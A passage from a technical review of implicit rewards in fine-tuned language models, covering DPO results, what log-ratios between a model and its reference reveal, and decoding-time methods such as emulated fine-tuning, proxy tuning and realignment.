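The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected from people. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones, and preferred DPO's 61 percent of the time and PPO's 57 percent when both models always chose the most probable next token. With more random sampling, PPO's results worsened much more than DPO's. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36 percent for DPO and 26 percent for PPO.

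In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54 percent of the time when its prompt also included an instruction to penalise unimportant detail, and 47 percent of the time without that instruction. GPT-4's choices matched people's 67 to 70 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, but a lead of a few points in such judgments is weak evidence.

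For the third task, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on a dataset of 170,000 conversations with an assistant, each ending in a preferred and a rejected reply. No suitable reference model existed, so they made one by training Pythia to imitate the preferred replies. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies GPT-4 judged better than the preferred replies in the dataset. It did about as well as or better than drawing 128 replies and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. This task provides little evidence about PPO, because the researchers tested only one PPO model, a public one, and found no prompt or sampling setting that made it beat the original Pythia.

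These experiments showed that the inverse formula yields a practical training method. They did not test whether the implicit reward matches the true one. The researchers could have compared the two rewards for each response in the film-review task, but they reported only how much true reward the trained models received.

### The missing constant and scale

The implicit reward doesn't measure how good the responses to one prompt are compared with those to another. Suppose every response to an easy question has a reward of 10. Fine-tuning then leaves every probability unchanged, so the log-ratios are all zero. The third response in the earlier example has a reward of only 2 but a log-ratio of 0.973, so a ranking by implicit reward would put it above all the answers to the easy question. The missing constant, β log Z(x), is the optimal policy's score on that prompt, so it measures how well a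 model can do there.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, have studied a more general version of this problem, where each action leads to a new situation and further choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 proof, for economic models, that behaviour determines the reward only up to a term that depends on the situation. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that one can recover the reward up to a single constant by observing the best behaviour for it under two discount factors, which set how much later rewards count, or in sufficiently different environments.

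This remedy isn't available when a whole response counts as one action, because nothing follows it. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged for every β and every reference model, so no number of additional fine-tuned models would reveal the constant. (If each token counts as an action, a further ambiguity arises over how to divide a response's reward among its tokens.)

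The scale of the reward also can't be recovered without knowing β, because multiplying the reward and β by the same factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Even a published β is enough only if the training algorithm did not rescale the reward.

Many algorithms do not. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training on verifiable rewards, draws several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) point out in *PoEM* that GRPO's standard form divides these rewards by their standard deviation, so doubling every reward has no effect. The standard deviation also varies between prompts, so a one-point lead counts for more on a prompt where rewards vary little, and even differences in implicit reward are not comparable across prompts.

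DPO loses the scale in another way, because its data record which response won but not by how much. In the film-review experiment, classifier scores of 0.9 and 0.8 produced the same label as scores of 0.9 and 0.1. If each pair has a single label and the labels don't contradict one another, the loss keeps falling as the difference in implicit reward grows, so the final scale depends partly on when training stops. Yang and colleagues cite later work by Fisch and others in which DPO's implicit rewards tended towards infinity, often in models that gave even the preferred responses almost no probability. Preferred responses can become this unlikely because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, and both can fall together.

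Hamidieh and colleagues encountered the missing scale when they tried to predict the result of training on a mixture of rewards. They averaged the log-ratios of models that had each been trained on one reward. The log-ratios partly cancelled, so their average was small. But a model trained on the averaged reward moved about as far from the reference model as the single-reward models had, because the algorithm rescaled its reward too. The researchers therefore had to enlarge the averaged log-ratios, by a factor of 1.63 for one mixture of four rewards.

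### A reward for any pair of models

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues observe in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) that any fine-tuned model is the optimal policy for some reward. This holds because when the reward is β log(π/π_ref), the formula for the optimal policy multiplies π_ref by π/π_ref, which gives π, and Z(x) is 1.

Every model passes this test, so passing it is no evidence about how a model was trained. Mitchell and colleagues computed implicit rewards for Llama-2-chat, which was trained with RLHF, and for Vicuna, which was trained only to imitate people's conversations with ChatGPT. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) cites the same result to argue that models trained by imitation and by DPO both implicitly learn a reward contained in their data. The result justifies calculating with the log-ratio, but it does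 not show that the data contained a reward.

A model that imitates its examples perfectly gives each response the same probability it has among the examples. The log-ratio then compares how common a response is in the examples with how common it was in the reference model's output. If the examples come from an assistant that opens every answer with a compliment, compliments get a high implicit reward, whether or not anyone wanted them.

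The implicit reward depends on the starting model, unlike a training reward. Suppose the examples contain the three responses in proportions of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, and β = 1. If a model starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and learns to match these proportions, its implicit reward for the third response is 2.0 points higher than for the first. If it starts with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, it ends with the same probabilities, but the difference is only 0.17 points. In penalised training on a fixed reward, different starting models lead to different final models, but the differences in implicit reward between responses are the same at the optimum.

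Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, make a stronger case for reading imitation as reward learning. They start from an objective that makes the model's behaviour match an expert's, with a KL penalty to keep the model near the reference model. They rewrite this as a joint search for a reward and its optimal policy, then substitute the known formula for that policy. When they measure the mismatch between model and expert by total variation distance, the result is the ordinary loss for imitating examples.

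The derivation needs assumptions about the initial reward, and the step that uses the total variation distance is valid only for rewards between −½ and ½, a limit that ordinary imitation training does not enforce. The reference model also appears in the loss only as a constant, so it has no influence on the training steps. Wang and colleagues note this and recommend smaller steps to keep the model close to its starting point. In one of their tests, smaller steps raised the win rate after a later round of DPO from 15.6 to 21.5 percent. Their result shows that imitation is compatible with a reward interpretation, but it does not identify a reward that existed before training.

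### Training that stops early

The log-ratio times β equals the training reward, up to the constant, if β is known, the reference model is fixed, and training reached the optimum. Training usually stops before the optimum, as Ziegler and colleagues found when they compared their policies with the best possible ones.

In the most favourable case, stopping early affects only the scale. Suppose each step multiplies the probability of every response by e^(η(r − βℓ)) and rescales, where ℓ is the response's current log-ratio and η is a small step size. After n steps, the log-ratio is

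ℓ = (r/β) × (1 − (1 − ηβ)^n)

plus a constant for the prompt. It is proportional to the reward throughout, and only the factor in front grows, from zero towards 1/β. Stopping early then has the same effect as using a larger β.

Ordinary policy-gradient steps behave differently. If each response had its own adjustable score, a step would change that score in proportion to the response's current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. In the example with three responses, the average reward is 0.7, so the first step changes the scores in the proportions −0.35, 0.09 and 0.26. The second response's score rises by 0.44 relative to the first, but the third's rises by only 0.17 relative to the second, although both gaps in reward are one point.

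The order can change too. If the reference probabilities were 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, the second response would gain about 150 times as much as the third, even though the third has a higher reward. An actual network shares its weights among all responses, so a step that raises the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. But the network still learns mostly from responses it samples often, so a rare response can keep a log-ratio near zero however good it is.

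Hamidieh and colleagues provide evidence that the log-ratios of trained models differ from the rewards used to train them by more than a scale factor. They trained 20 copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with GRPO for 28 steps, rewarding each copy on a different simple measure of text, such as readability or variety of vocabulary. If every copy had reached the optimum for its original reward, its log-ratios would match its rewards except for a scale factor and a constant for each prompt, and the 20 sets of log-ratios would vary in as many independent ways as the 20 rewards. The log-ratios varied in about half as many.

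A second experiment used ten models, each trained with PPO on a different public reward model. The researchers tried to reconstruct each model's log-ratios from those of the other nine, and each reward from the other nine. The reconstructions explained a median of 88 percent of the variation in the log-ratios but only 50 percent in the rewards. At the optimum, the two figures would be about equal. The changes in the models were therefore more alike than the rewards were. The paper offers several possible explanations, including that the reference model has only a few tendencies that training can easily amplify.

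The log-ratios still retained much of the reward. The same researchers trained one model to answer mathematics problems correctly and another to answer briefly, for 100 steps each. If the log-ratios capture the rewards, a weighted combination of them should predict the behavior of a model trained on the same weighted combination of rewards. For three sets of weights, the prediction came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's accuracy and 15 tokens of its average length.

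The accuracy of the predictions depended on the training method. In tests with 32 mixtures of the simple text measures, predictions from models trained with GRPO were always closer to the real trained model than the reference model was. With models trained by DPO on a fixed set of responses, this was true for only 13 mixtures, even though the predicted models got about the right reward. Two models can therefore get similar rewards and still have quite different log-ratios.

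### Several stages of training

Developers commonly train a model in several stages, and the log-ratio between the first and last checkpoints is the sum of the log-ratios for the individual stages. Suppose the first stage reaches the optimum for a reward r_1 with penalty β_1, and the second starts from the resulting model, uses it as the reference, and reaches the optimum for r_2 with β_2. Over both stages, the log-ratio is

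r_1/β_1 + r_2/β_2

plus a constant for each prompt. With β_1 = 0.1 and β_2 = 0.5, a point of the first reward counts five times as much as a point of the second. Without the checkpoint from between the stages, nobody can tell from the models alone how much each reward contributed. The implicit rewards that Mitchell and colleagues computed for Llama-2-chat have this difficulty, because they span both a stage of imitation and a stage of RLHF.

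If the penalty in the second stage is instead measured from the original model, the log-ratio at the optimum is r_2/β_2 and does not depend on the first stage, although the first stage may still affect how close training gets to that optimum. Reading the reward back therefore requires knowing which model was the reference in each stage. The same applies when developers update the reference during a single stage. With the same reward and β throughout, and enough training to reach the optimum each time, using k reference models in turn is equivalent to training once with β/k.

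### Training without a penalty

Several recent training recipes omit the KL penalty. This sets β to 0, so the formula would divide by zero, and more than one model often maximizes expected reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses the common case where a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A model that always gives the same correct answer gets the maximum expected reward, and so does one that spreads its probability over all the correct answers. If at least two answers are correct, infinitely many models are optimal.

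As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the optimal model approaches one of them, the reference model restricted to correct answers. Dymetman calls this the filtered model and proves that, of all models that are always correct, it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. If the reference model was right half the time, the log-ratio is log 2, or 0.69, for every correct answer and minus infinity for every wrong one. The log-ratios separate right answers from wrong ones exactly as the reward does, but the gap between them is infinite.

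Other successful models can have quite different log-ratios. The table uses probabilities from Dymetman's example, which has five possible answers, the first three of them correct. The spread model answers correctly 93 percent of the time and the concentrated model 98 percent.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Spread model | Its log-ratio | Concentrated model | Its log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
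| First | 1 | 0.10 | 0.186 | 0.62 | 0.05 | −0.69 |
| Second | 1 | 0.22 | 0.409 | 0.62 | 0.05 | −1.48 |
| Third | 1 | 0.18 | 0.335 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 1.59 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.25 | 0.028 | −2.19 | 0.01 | −3.22 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0.25 | 0.042 | −1.78 | 0.01 | −3.22 |

The log-ratios resemble the reward in the spread model but not in the concentrated one, where the gap between the second and third answers, which are equally correct, is larger than the gap between the second answer and the wrong ones. Yet the concentrated model has the higher expected reward, and it is still better under a KL penalty if β is below about 0.064. Dymetman argues that when a network can't represent the filtered model, a very small β tends to push it towards such concentrated solutions.

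The outcome of training without a penalty therefore depends on the path training takes. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that this path tends to stay close to the starting model. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Some copies learned by GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty, and others by imitating example answers. The researchers varied the settings across dozens of training runs to compare the two methods at equal accuracy on the new task. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their performance on unrelated tests, while those trained by imitation lost much more.

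On the chemistry questions, they also tested whether the advantage came from learning from wrong answers or from training on the model's own output. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while one that used right and wrong answers from outside sources behaved like imitation. The KL divergence therefore stayed small because the model trained on its own output.

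The divergence predicted how much a model forgot. It accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition task, where training could run to completion, and 71 percent in the language models. The divergence was averaged over the original model's responses, the reverse of the usual direction for the penalty. Changes in the weights were much poorer predictors. Mukherjee and colleagues had reported that many weights stayed unchanged, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to a 16-bit number format that rounds small changes away. When they trained in 32-bit, their models performed equally well and the pattern did not appear.

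Shenfeld and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the closeness. Sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers produces the always-correct distribution closest to that model. They prove that, under certain conditions, repeatedly filtering and refitting leads to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model, among those the model can represent. The proof assumes that any mixture of two representable policies is also representable, or a similar regularity condition, which neural networks need not satisfy.

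Ordinary gradient steps can also depart from this ideal. If each answer had its own adjustable score, a step would raise the scores of correct answers in proportion to their current probabilities, so common correct answers would become even more likely relative to rare ones. This fits the evidence Dymetman cites that reinforcement learning often makes a model's first answer more accurate but reduces the variety of solutions it produces over many attempts. A model can stay fairly close to its starting point and still change the relative probabilities of its correct answers.

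Many algorithms also use clipping to limit how far the policy can move in a single step. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) shows that this bounds the KL divergence of each small step even without a penalty. But the bound is relative to the previous version of the model, not the original. If many steps push in the same direction, their log-ratios add up, and for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the total, so a thousand such steps could produce up to about a million times the divergence of one.

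Under the idealised update described earlier, the reward could still be read back from a model trained without a penalty. With β = 0, n steps of size η give a log-ratio of nηr plus a constant, so the model is optimal for an effective β of 1/(nη), which depends on the length of training. For rewards of 0 and 1, one can check how far a real model is from this ideal by sampling several correct answers to the same prompt and comparing their log-ratios, which would all be equal in the ideal case.

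## Adding one model's fine-tuning to another at decoding time, 2023 to 2025

The log-ratio between a small model and its fine-tuned version can also steer a larger model. In late 2023 and early 2024, two research groups added it to the predictions of large models that had not been fine-tuned, and got responses much like those of fine-tuned large models. They added it during decoding, when a model picks its response one token at a time, which left the large model's weights unchanged. This appealed to people who couldn't afford to fine-tune the largest models or had no access to their weights. DExperts, a method from 2021, had already used the same arithmetic to make text less toxic.

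### Emulated fine-tuning

A base model has had only its initial training in predicting text, called pretraining. Mitchell and colleagues took a small base model, its fine-tuned version and a large base model. They treated the small pair's log-ratio as a reward and the large base model as the reference, and applied the formula for the optimal policy:

π_new(y|x) = π_large(y|x) × (π_tuned(y|x) / π_small(y|x)) / Z(x)

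They call this emulated fine-tuning. The implicit reward is β times the log-ratio, and the formula divides by β, so β cancels. The method therefore doesn't need the scale or the constant that are missing when one reads a reward back from two models. But it assumes that the small model's reward suits the large model. If fine-tuning at both sizes reached the optimum for the same reward and the same β, π_new would be exactly the fine-tuned large model.

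Computing Z(x) would again mean summing over all possible responses, so Mitchell and colleagues apply the formula to each next token, where the sum has only one term per token in the vocabulary. Their example is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The table follows this example, with invented probabilities and only three possible tokens.

| Next token | Small base | Small fine-tuned | Log-ratio | Large base | Combined |
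|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Boston | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 1955 | 0.50 | 0.04 | −2.53 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

For "Paris", the calculation is 0.40 × 0.36/0.20 = 0.72. The other two products are 0.10 and 0.044, and dividing all three by their total, 0.864, gives the last column. The small fine-tuned model has learned to answer with a place, but it gives the wrong city the highest probability. The large base model ranks Paris above the wrong city but puts the year of birth first. Only the combination ranks Paris, the right answer, first.

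### Why renormalising at each token changes the result

Applying the formula token by token gives a different distribution from reweighting whole responses. Suppose a response has two tokens, an opening (A or B) and an ending (good or bad). The large base model chooses each opening half the time. It chooses the good ending 90 percent of the time after A and 10 percent of the time after B. In the small pair, fine-tuning did not change the probabilities of the openings. After either opening, it multiplied the probability of a good ending by 1.8 and that of a bad ending by 0.2.

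| Response | Large base | Small pair's ratio | Reweighting whole responses | Renormalising at each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| A, bad | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B, good | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| B, bad | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Reweighting whole responses makes opening B rare, because the large model seldom ends well after it. The token-by-token method still chooses B half the time, because its first step doesn't account for the endings. After B, it rescales the probabilities of the endings to sum to 1, however poor the endings are. As a result, 26 percent of its responses end badly, compared with 10 percent when whole responses are reweighted. The two methods agree if the large model is the small base model, because the reweighted probabilities at every step then already sum to 1.

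The difference can be large in real models. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and multiplied the probabilities to find people who fit both. They scored 200 completions in two ways and compared the scores with GPT-2's probabilities for the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 when they multiplied the probabilities of whole completions and 0.090 when they multiplied and renormalised at each token. The token-by-token method gave too much weight to "a great guy", which starts with words that are likely after either prompt, and too little to "Carl Sagan". This test involved no log-ratio, so the error in emulated fine-tuning may be larger or smaller.

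Chan and colleagues reduce the error with sequential Monte Carlo, a method that extends many partial responses in parallel. It gives each one a weight that corrects for the renormalisation, drops those with low weights and copies those with high weights. With enough partial responses, the result approaches the whole-response distribution, but each finished response takes more computation.

### Scaling pretraining and fine-tuning separately

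Mitchell and colleagues used their method to study what a larger model gains at each stage of training. In three model families from 2023, Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon, they combined a large base model with a small pair's log-ratio, and a small base model with a large pair's log-ratio. The small models had 7 billion weights and the largest had between 65 and 180 billion. They used 512 prompts, half everyday requests and half questions from a Reddit forum. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each response and estimated the probability that a critical user would be satisfied.

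On a scale where the small fine-tuned model scores 0 and the large fine-tuned model scores 1, the averages were:

| Combination | Factuality | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Large base model, small pair's log-ratio | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Small base model, large pair's log-ratio | 0.31 | 0.73 |

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that larger-scale pretraining mainly adds knowledge and larger-scale fine-tuning mainly adds helpfulness. The helpfulness result held for every family and both sets of prompts, but the factuality result was less uniform. With Llama-1 on the Reddit questions, the small base model with the large log-ratio did better on factuality, at 0.79 against 0.43. With Falcon, the same kind of combination scored −2.39 and −1.53, far worse than the small fine-tuned model. The average of 0.31 appears to count these two scores as zero. The researchers ran the largest Falcon models at reduced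 precision in that test, which may have contributed to the low scores.

Mitchell and colleagues also mixed the log-ratios of two 7-billion-weight models, one they had trained to be helpful and one they had trained to be harmless. Varying the proportions during decoding gave a smooth range of compromises between the two goals, and using a 70-billion-weight base model improved the whole range.

The method helped less on programming problems. Llama-2-chat with 7 billion weights solved 12.8 percent of the 164 problems in the HumanEval test, and the 70-billion-weight version solved 28.0 percent. The emulated large model solved 22.0 percent, but the large base model alone solved 20.7 percent, so adding the small pair's log-ratio gained only about two problems. The same sum equals the small fine-tuned model's log-probabilities plus the difference between those of the two base models. Multiplying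 this difference by 1.5 raised the score to 25.6 percent. On the Reddit questions, such amplification reduced factual errors but made the responses somewhat less helpful.

### Proxy tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) arrived at the same formula in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* and tested it on standard benchmarks. They steered Llama-2 base models with 13 and 70 billion weights, using the log-ratio between the 7-billion-weight Llama-2-chat and its base model. The table gives the results for the 70-billion-weight model, in percent.

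| Test | Large base | Small fine-tuned | Proxy-tuned | Large fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems, correct | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice, correct | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, written answers, true and informative | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| Hateful prompts, toxic responses | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

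Liu, Han and colleagues report that proxy tuning closed 88 percent of the gap between the large base model and the large fine-tuned model, and 91 percent for the 13-billion-weight model. These averages make the method look better than it is, because base models are very bad at following instructions. By the same measure, the small fine-tuned model alone closed about 76 percent of the gap to the large one. On arithmetic, proxy tuning closed only about half of the gap.

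In the written answers, the proxy-tuned model was more truthful than the directly fine-tuned one (92.3 versus 85.8 percent) but slightly less informative. The paper suggests that changing a model's weights can damage some of its knowledge, while decoding-time methods leave that knowledge intact.

In arithmetic solutions, the log-ratio raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right, where it states the result. In answers to misleading questions, the words it promoted most included "Here", "Additionally" and "While". This fits the view that instruction tuning mostly changes reasoning and style.

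Adding a larger base model often didn't help when the small model had specialised in one field. When the small model was a 7-billion-weight model trained on Python code, the combination did worse than the small model alone in three of four comparisons. On one test, the small model solved 53.6 percent of the problems, while its combination with the 13-billion-weight base model solved 42.8 percent. Larger-scale general pretraining apparently doesn't help much once a model has had extensive training in the field.

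When the model's weights are available, an alternative to proxy tuning is LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. On the 70-billion-weight model, LoRA reached 75.3 percent on trivia questions and 63.0 percent on arithmetic, while proxy tuning with a small model trained for each task reached 62.7 and 53.9 percent. However, LoRA took about 15 times as long to train as the small model.

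Both methods run three models for every token. In Liu, Han and colleagues' tests, this took about 2.4 times as long as running a fine-tuned model with 13 billion weights, and 1.5 times as long at 70 billion. Running the models in parallel removed most of the delay but used three processors instead of one. Mitchell and colleagues sped up decoding by having the small fine-tuned model draft several tokens, which the two base models check in one pass. Because the small model agrees with the three models combined on most tokens, this raised the speed from about 6 tokens per second to between 14 and 15, compared with 9.3 for an ordinary 70-billion-weight model.

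### Changing β after training

Developers normally find the best penalty β by training a separate model for each value they try. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed that one fine-tuned model is enough in theory. At the optimum, the log-ratio is r/β plus a constant for the prompt. Multiplying it by λ gives r/(β/λ) plus another constant, which is the log-ratio of the optimal policy for a penalty of β/λ.

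In the earlier example with three responses, the log-ratios for β = 1 were −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. Doubling them, adding them to the log reference probabilities, then exponentiating and normalizing gives probabilities of 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801, which is exactly the optimal policy for β = 0.5.

For a real model, the method multiplies the fine-tuned model's token scores by λ and the reference model's by 1 − λ, adds them, and uses softmax to turn the sums into token probabilities. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Values in between weaken the fine-tuning, and values above 1 strengthen it. Except at 0 and 1, the result is again an approximation, because softmax renormalises at each token.

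To test the approximation, Liu, Guo and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts with different values of β and compared them with realigned versions of a single model trained with β = 0.1. They varied λ from 0.5 to 10 and had Google's PaLM 2 judge summaries of 1,000 posts. The realigned and retrained models had similar win rates, and both sets of results indicated that a β below 0.1 would be better. They also measured how often each model gave the human-preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token than the other summary. On this measure, the gap between the realigned and retrained models grew as λ rose.

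Large values of λ can also degrade the text. Asked how to make a fake credit card, Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, gave instructions at λ = 0, a coherent warning at λ = 1, and a warning with garbled words at λ = 10. In another experiment, PaLM 2 had to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without inventing anything. It invented content at low λ, and at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

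Realignment doubles the time and memory needed for decoding, so the paper suggests using it to find a promising β and then training one final model. For Zephyr, trained with β = 0.1, tests of realignment suggested that doubling β would reduce performance only slightly. A model retrained with β = 0.2 scored 7.23 out of 10 on a test of conversation, against 7.37 for the original, and kept more of its mathematical ability. Mixing the two models' weights instead of their token scores avoids the extra decoding time and memory, but it performed worse.

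### Training the difference itself

Developers replace their base models every few months and usually have to fine-tune again each time. Emulated fine-tuning can carry old fine-tuning over to a new base model by adding the difference between the log-probabilities of the old fine-tuned model and its base, but both old models then have to run beside the new one. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) needs only one extra model, because it trains a network to output that difference directly.

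The reward network starts as a copy of the base model, and its output for each token in the vocabulary is treated as that token's reward. Each training step adds these rewards to the frozen base model's log-probabilities, applies softmax, and adjusts only the reward network so that the combination gives more probability to the example responses. To use the reward network with a new base model, one adds its rewards to that model's log-probabilities.

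Emulated fine-tuning gets the difference by subtracting one trained model from another, whereas portable reward tuning trains a network to learn the difference directly. The two methods are equally expressive in principle, because every fine-tuned model corresponds to some set of token rewards. The language models in these experiments learned by imitating examples, so a high reward doesn't necessarily reflect anyone's preference.

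Decoding was faster in both of the researchers' tests:

| Small model and new base model | New base model alone | Portable reward tuning | Emulated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B | 26.0 ms per token | 27.8 ms | 39.8 ms |
| Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-3 8B | 17.1 ms per token | 22.7 ms | 24.4 ms |

Training is somewhat slower than ordinary fine-tuning because the frozen base model has to run alongside the reward network. In tests with image models, each step took 21 to 30 percent longer. On arithmetic and instruction following, accuracy was comparable to that of emulated fine-tuning across Llama, Qwen and Falcon models. In some of these tests, the new base model was both larger and from a later generation.

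Chijiwa and colleagues also prove that if the new base model's probabilities are close to the old one's, and no token's reward is too extreme, the two tuned models will be close too. This covers minor updates to the base model but gives little assurance about a much better one, where reusing the old fine-tuning would be most valuable.

### Contrastive decoding

A related technique, contrastive decoding, dates from before emulated fine-tuning. It compares a large model with a small one and favours tokens to which the large model gives much more probability than the small one does. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) points out that if the two models are instead the same model after and before fine-tuning, the quantity being compared is the implicit reward of each token, apart from a constant factor. The paper scores each candidate token by

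(1 − α) × log-ratio + α × log π_tuned

where α lies between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary decoding, and lower values put more weight on the implicit reward. This is closely related to realignment: if one always picks the highest-scoring token, it gives the same text as λ = 1/α, so α = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 2. The method first excludes tokens that are much less probable than the fine-tuned model's favourite. It maximises the implicit reward only approximately, because it chooses one token at a time and also gives weight to the fine-tuned model's own probabilities.

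The paper uses the technique to improve a strong model with help from a weaker one. The researchers used DPO to fine-tune models with 3 billion weights, then generated responses by contrasting each model with its earlier version. They trained models with 7 or 8 billion weights to imitate these responses. Finally, they applied DPO to the larger models, treating the contrastive responses as preferred and the larger models' own responses as rejected.

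The average score on two tests of instruction-following, in percent, rose at each step:

| Training of the stronger model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released version | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Imitating the weak model's ordinary responses | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Imitating its contrastive responses | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Imitating its contrastive responses, then DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

The second and third rows differ only in decoding method, and this difference accounts for most of the gain. Scores from a separate reward model were high for α between 0 and 0.5 and fell sharply above that, so here a higher implicit reward went with better responses. Gains were larger when the weak and strong models were closer in size. After this training, the strong model runs alone at normal speed. Methods published in 2026 train a student model directly on the combined probabilities.

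### Different vocabularies and gaps in knowledge

Adding scores token by token requires all the models to share a vocabulary. Llama 2 and Llama 3 have different vocabularies, so a log-ratio from one can't be added directly to the other's scores. A portable reward therefore can't be transferred this way once the developer changes the vocabulary. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for bytes, the units in which computers store text.

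The methods also need the large model's probabilities, which companies may not provide in full. When Liu, Han and colleagues tried to update GPT-3.5's knowledge of recent events, OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable tokens and did not let them continue a partial response, so they used multiple-choice questions with one-token answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 percent, although the small fine-tuned model scored only 37.2 percent alone. They had trained the small model on articles retrieved for the test questions, so a realistic update might have helped less.

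A small pair can also distort the large model's output on subjects where both small models are weak. If fine-tuning raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the formula makes that token 100 times more likely relative to the others, even if the change was an accident. Mitchell and colleagues worried that the ratio between the two base models could cause a similar problem, so they tried ignoring it for tokens to which the small fine-tuned model gave low probability. The mildest version reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per response, but stricter versions increased them to about 0.35.

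Chijiwa and colleagues found a clearer failure in programming. Their Falcon3 reward network came from a model with 1 billion weights that had barely improved at writing code during training. When they attached it to base models with 7 and 10 billion weights, those models solved fewer programming problems than without it.

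## Rewards for single tokens, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, researchers began using the log-ratios of single tokens to identify which parts of a response made it good or bad. People and programs usually judge only the finished response, and a single verdict on a long mathematics solution does little to show where the reasoning went wrong.

A token's log-ratio contains information of this kind, but it combines the token's reward with the change in expected reward from the rest of the response.

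### What one token's log-ratio measures

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its log-ratio is a sum of token log-ratios. To interpret one term of the sum, we need the value of a prefix, where a prefix s is the prompt plus the tokens chosen so far. Let c stand for a possible completion of the prefix and R(c) for the reward that the completion still earns. The value is

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(c|s) e^(R(c)/β)

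This is a kind of average of the remaining reward over the reference model's completions, with extra weight on those with the highest reward. For the prompt alone it equals β log Z(x), and for a finished response it is zero.

To get the optimal policy's probabilities after a prefix, we restrict the formula for π* to responses that begin with that prefix and rescale:

π*(c|s) = π_ref(c|s) e^(R(c)/β) / e^(V(s)/β)

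Now take a single next token a, which earns a reward r(s,a) and leads to the longer prefix s′. Adding up the probabilities of all completions that begin with a gives

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) e^((r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s))/β)

and taking logarithms gives

β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived this equation for language models in *From r to Q*. The right-hand side is an advantage, the reinforcement-learning term for how much better an action is than what was expected before it was taken. The derivation relies on the prefix and the chosen token completely determining the next prefix.

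When we sum the equation over a whole response, every value except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels. This leaves the total reward minus β log Z(x), as in the formula for whole responses. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the KL divergence between two models' whole responses equals the expected sum of their divergences at each token, so penalising either one leads to the same optimal policy.

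### A token with no reward and a large log-ratio

Suppose every response to an algebra question has three tokens: an opening word, a colon and an answer. The reference model opens with "Solution" 20 percent of the time and "Guess" the other 80 percent. It answers correctly 90 percent of the time after "Solution" and 10 percent of the time after "Guess". A correct answer earns a reward of 3, all of it on the last token, and β is 1.

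The value is 1.79 for the prompt, 2.90 after "Solution" and 1.07 after "Guess". The colon is certain, so it changes nothing. The optimal policy's log-ratios are:

| Response | Opening word | Colon | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Solution", correct | 1.11 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.21 |
| "Guess", correct | −0.72 | 0 | 1.93 | 1.21 |
| "Solution", wrong | 1.11 | 0 | −2.90 | −1.79 |
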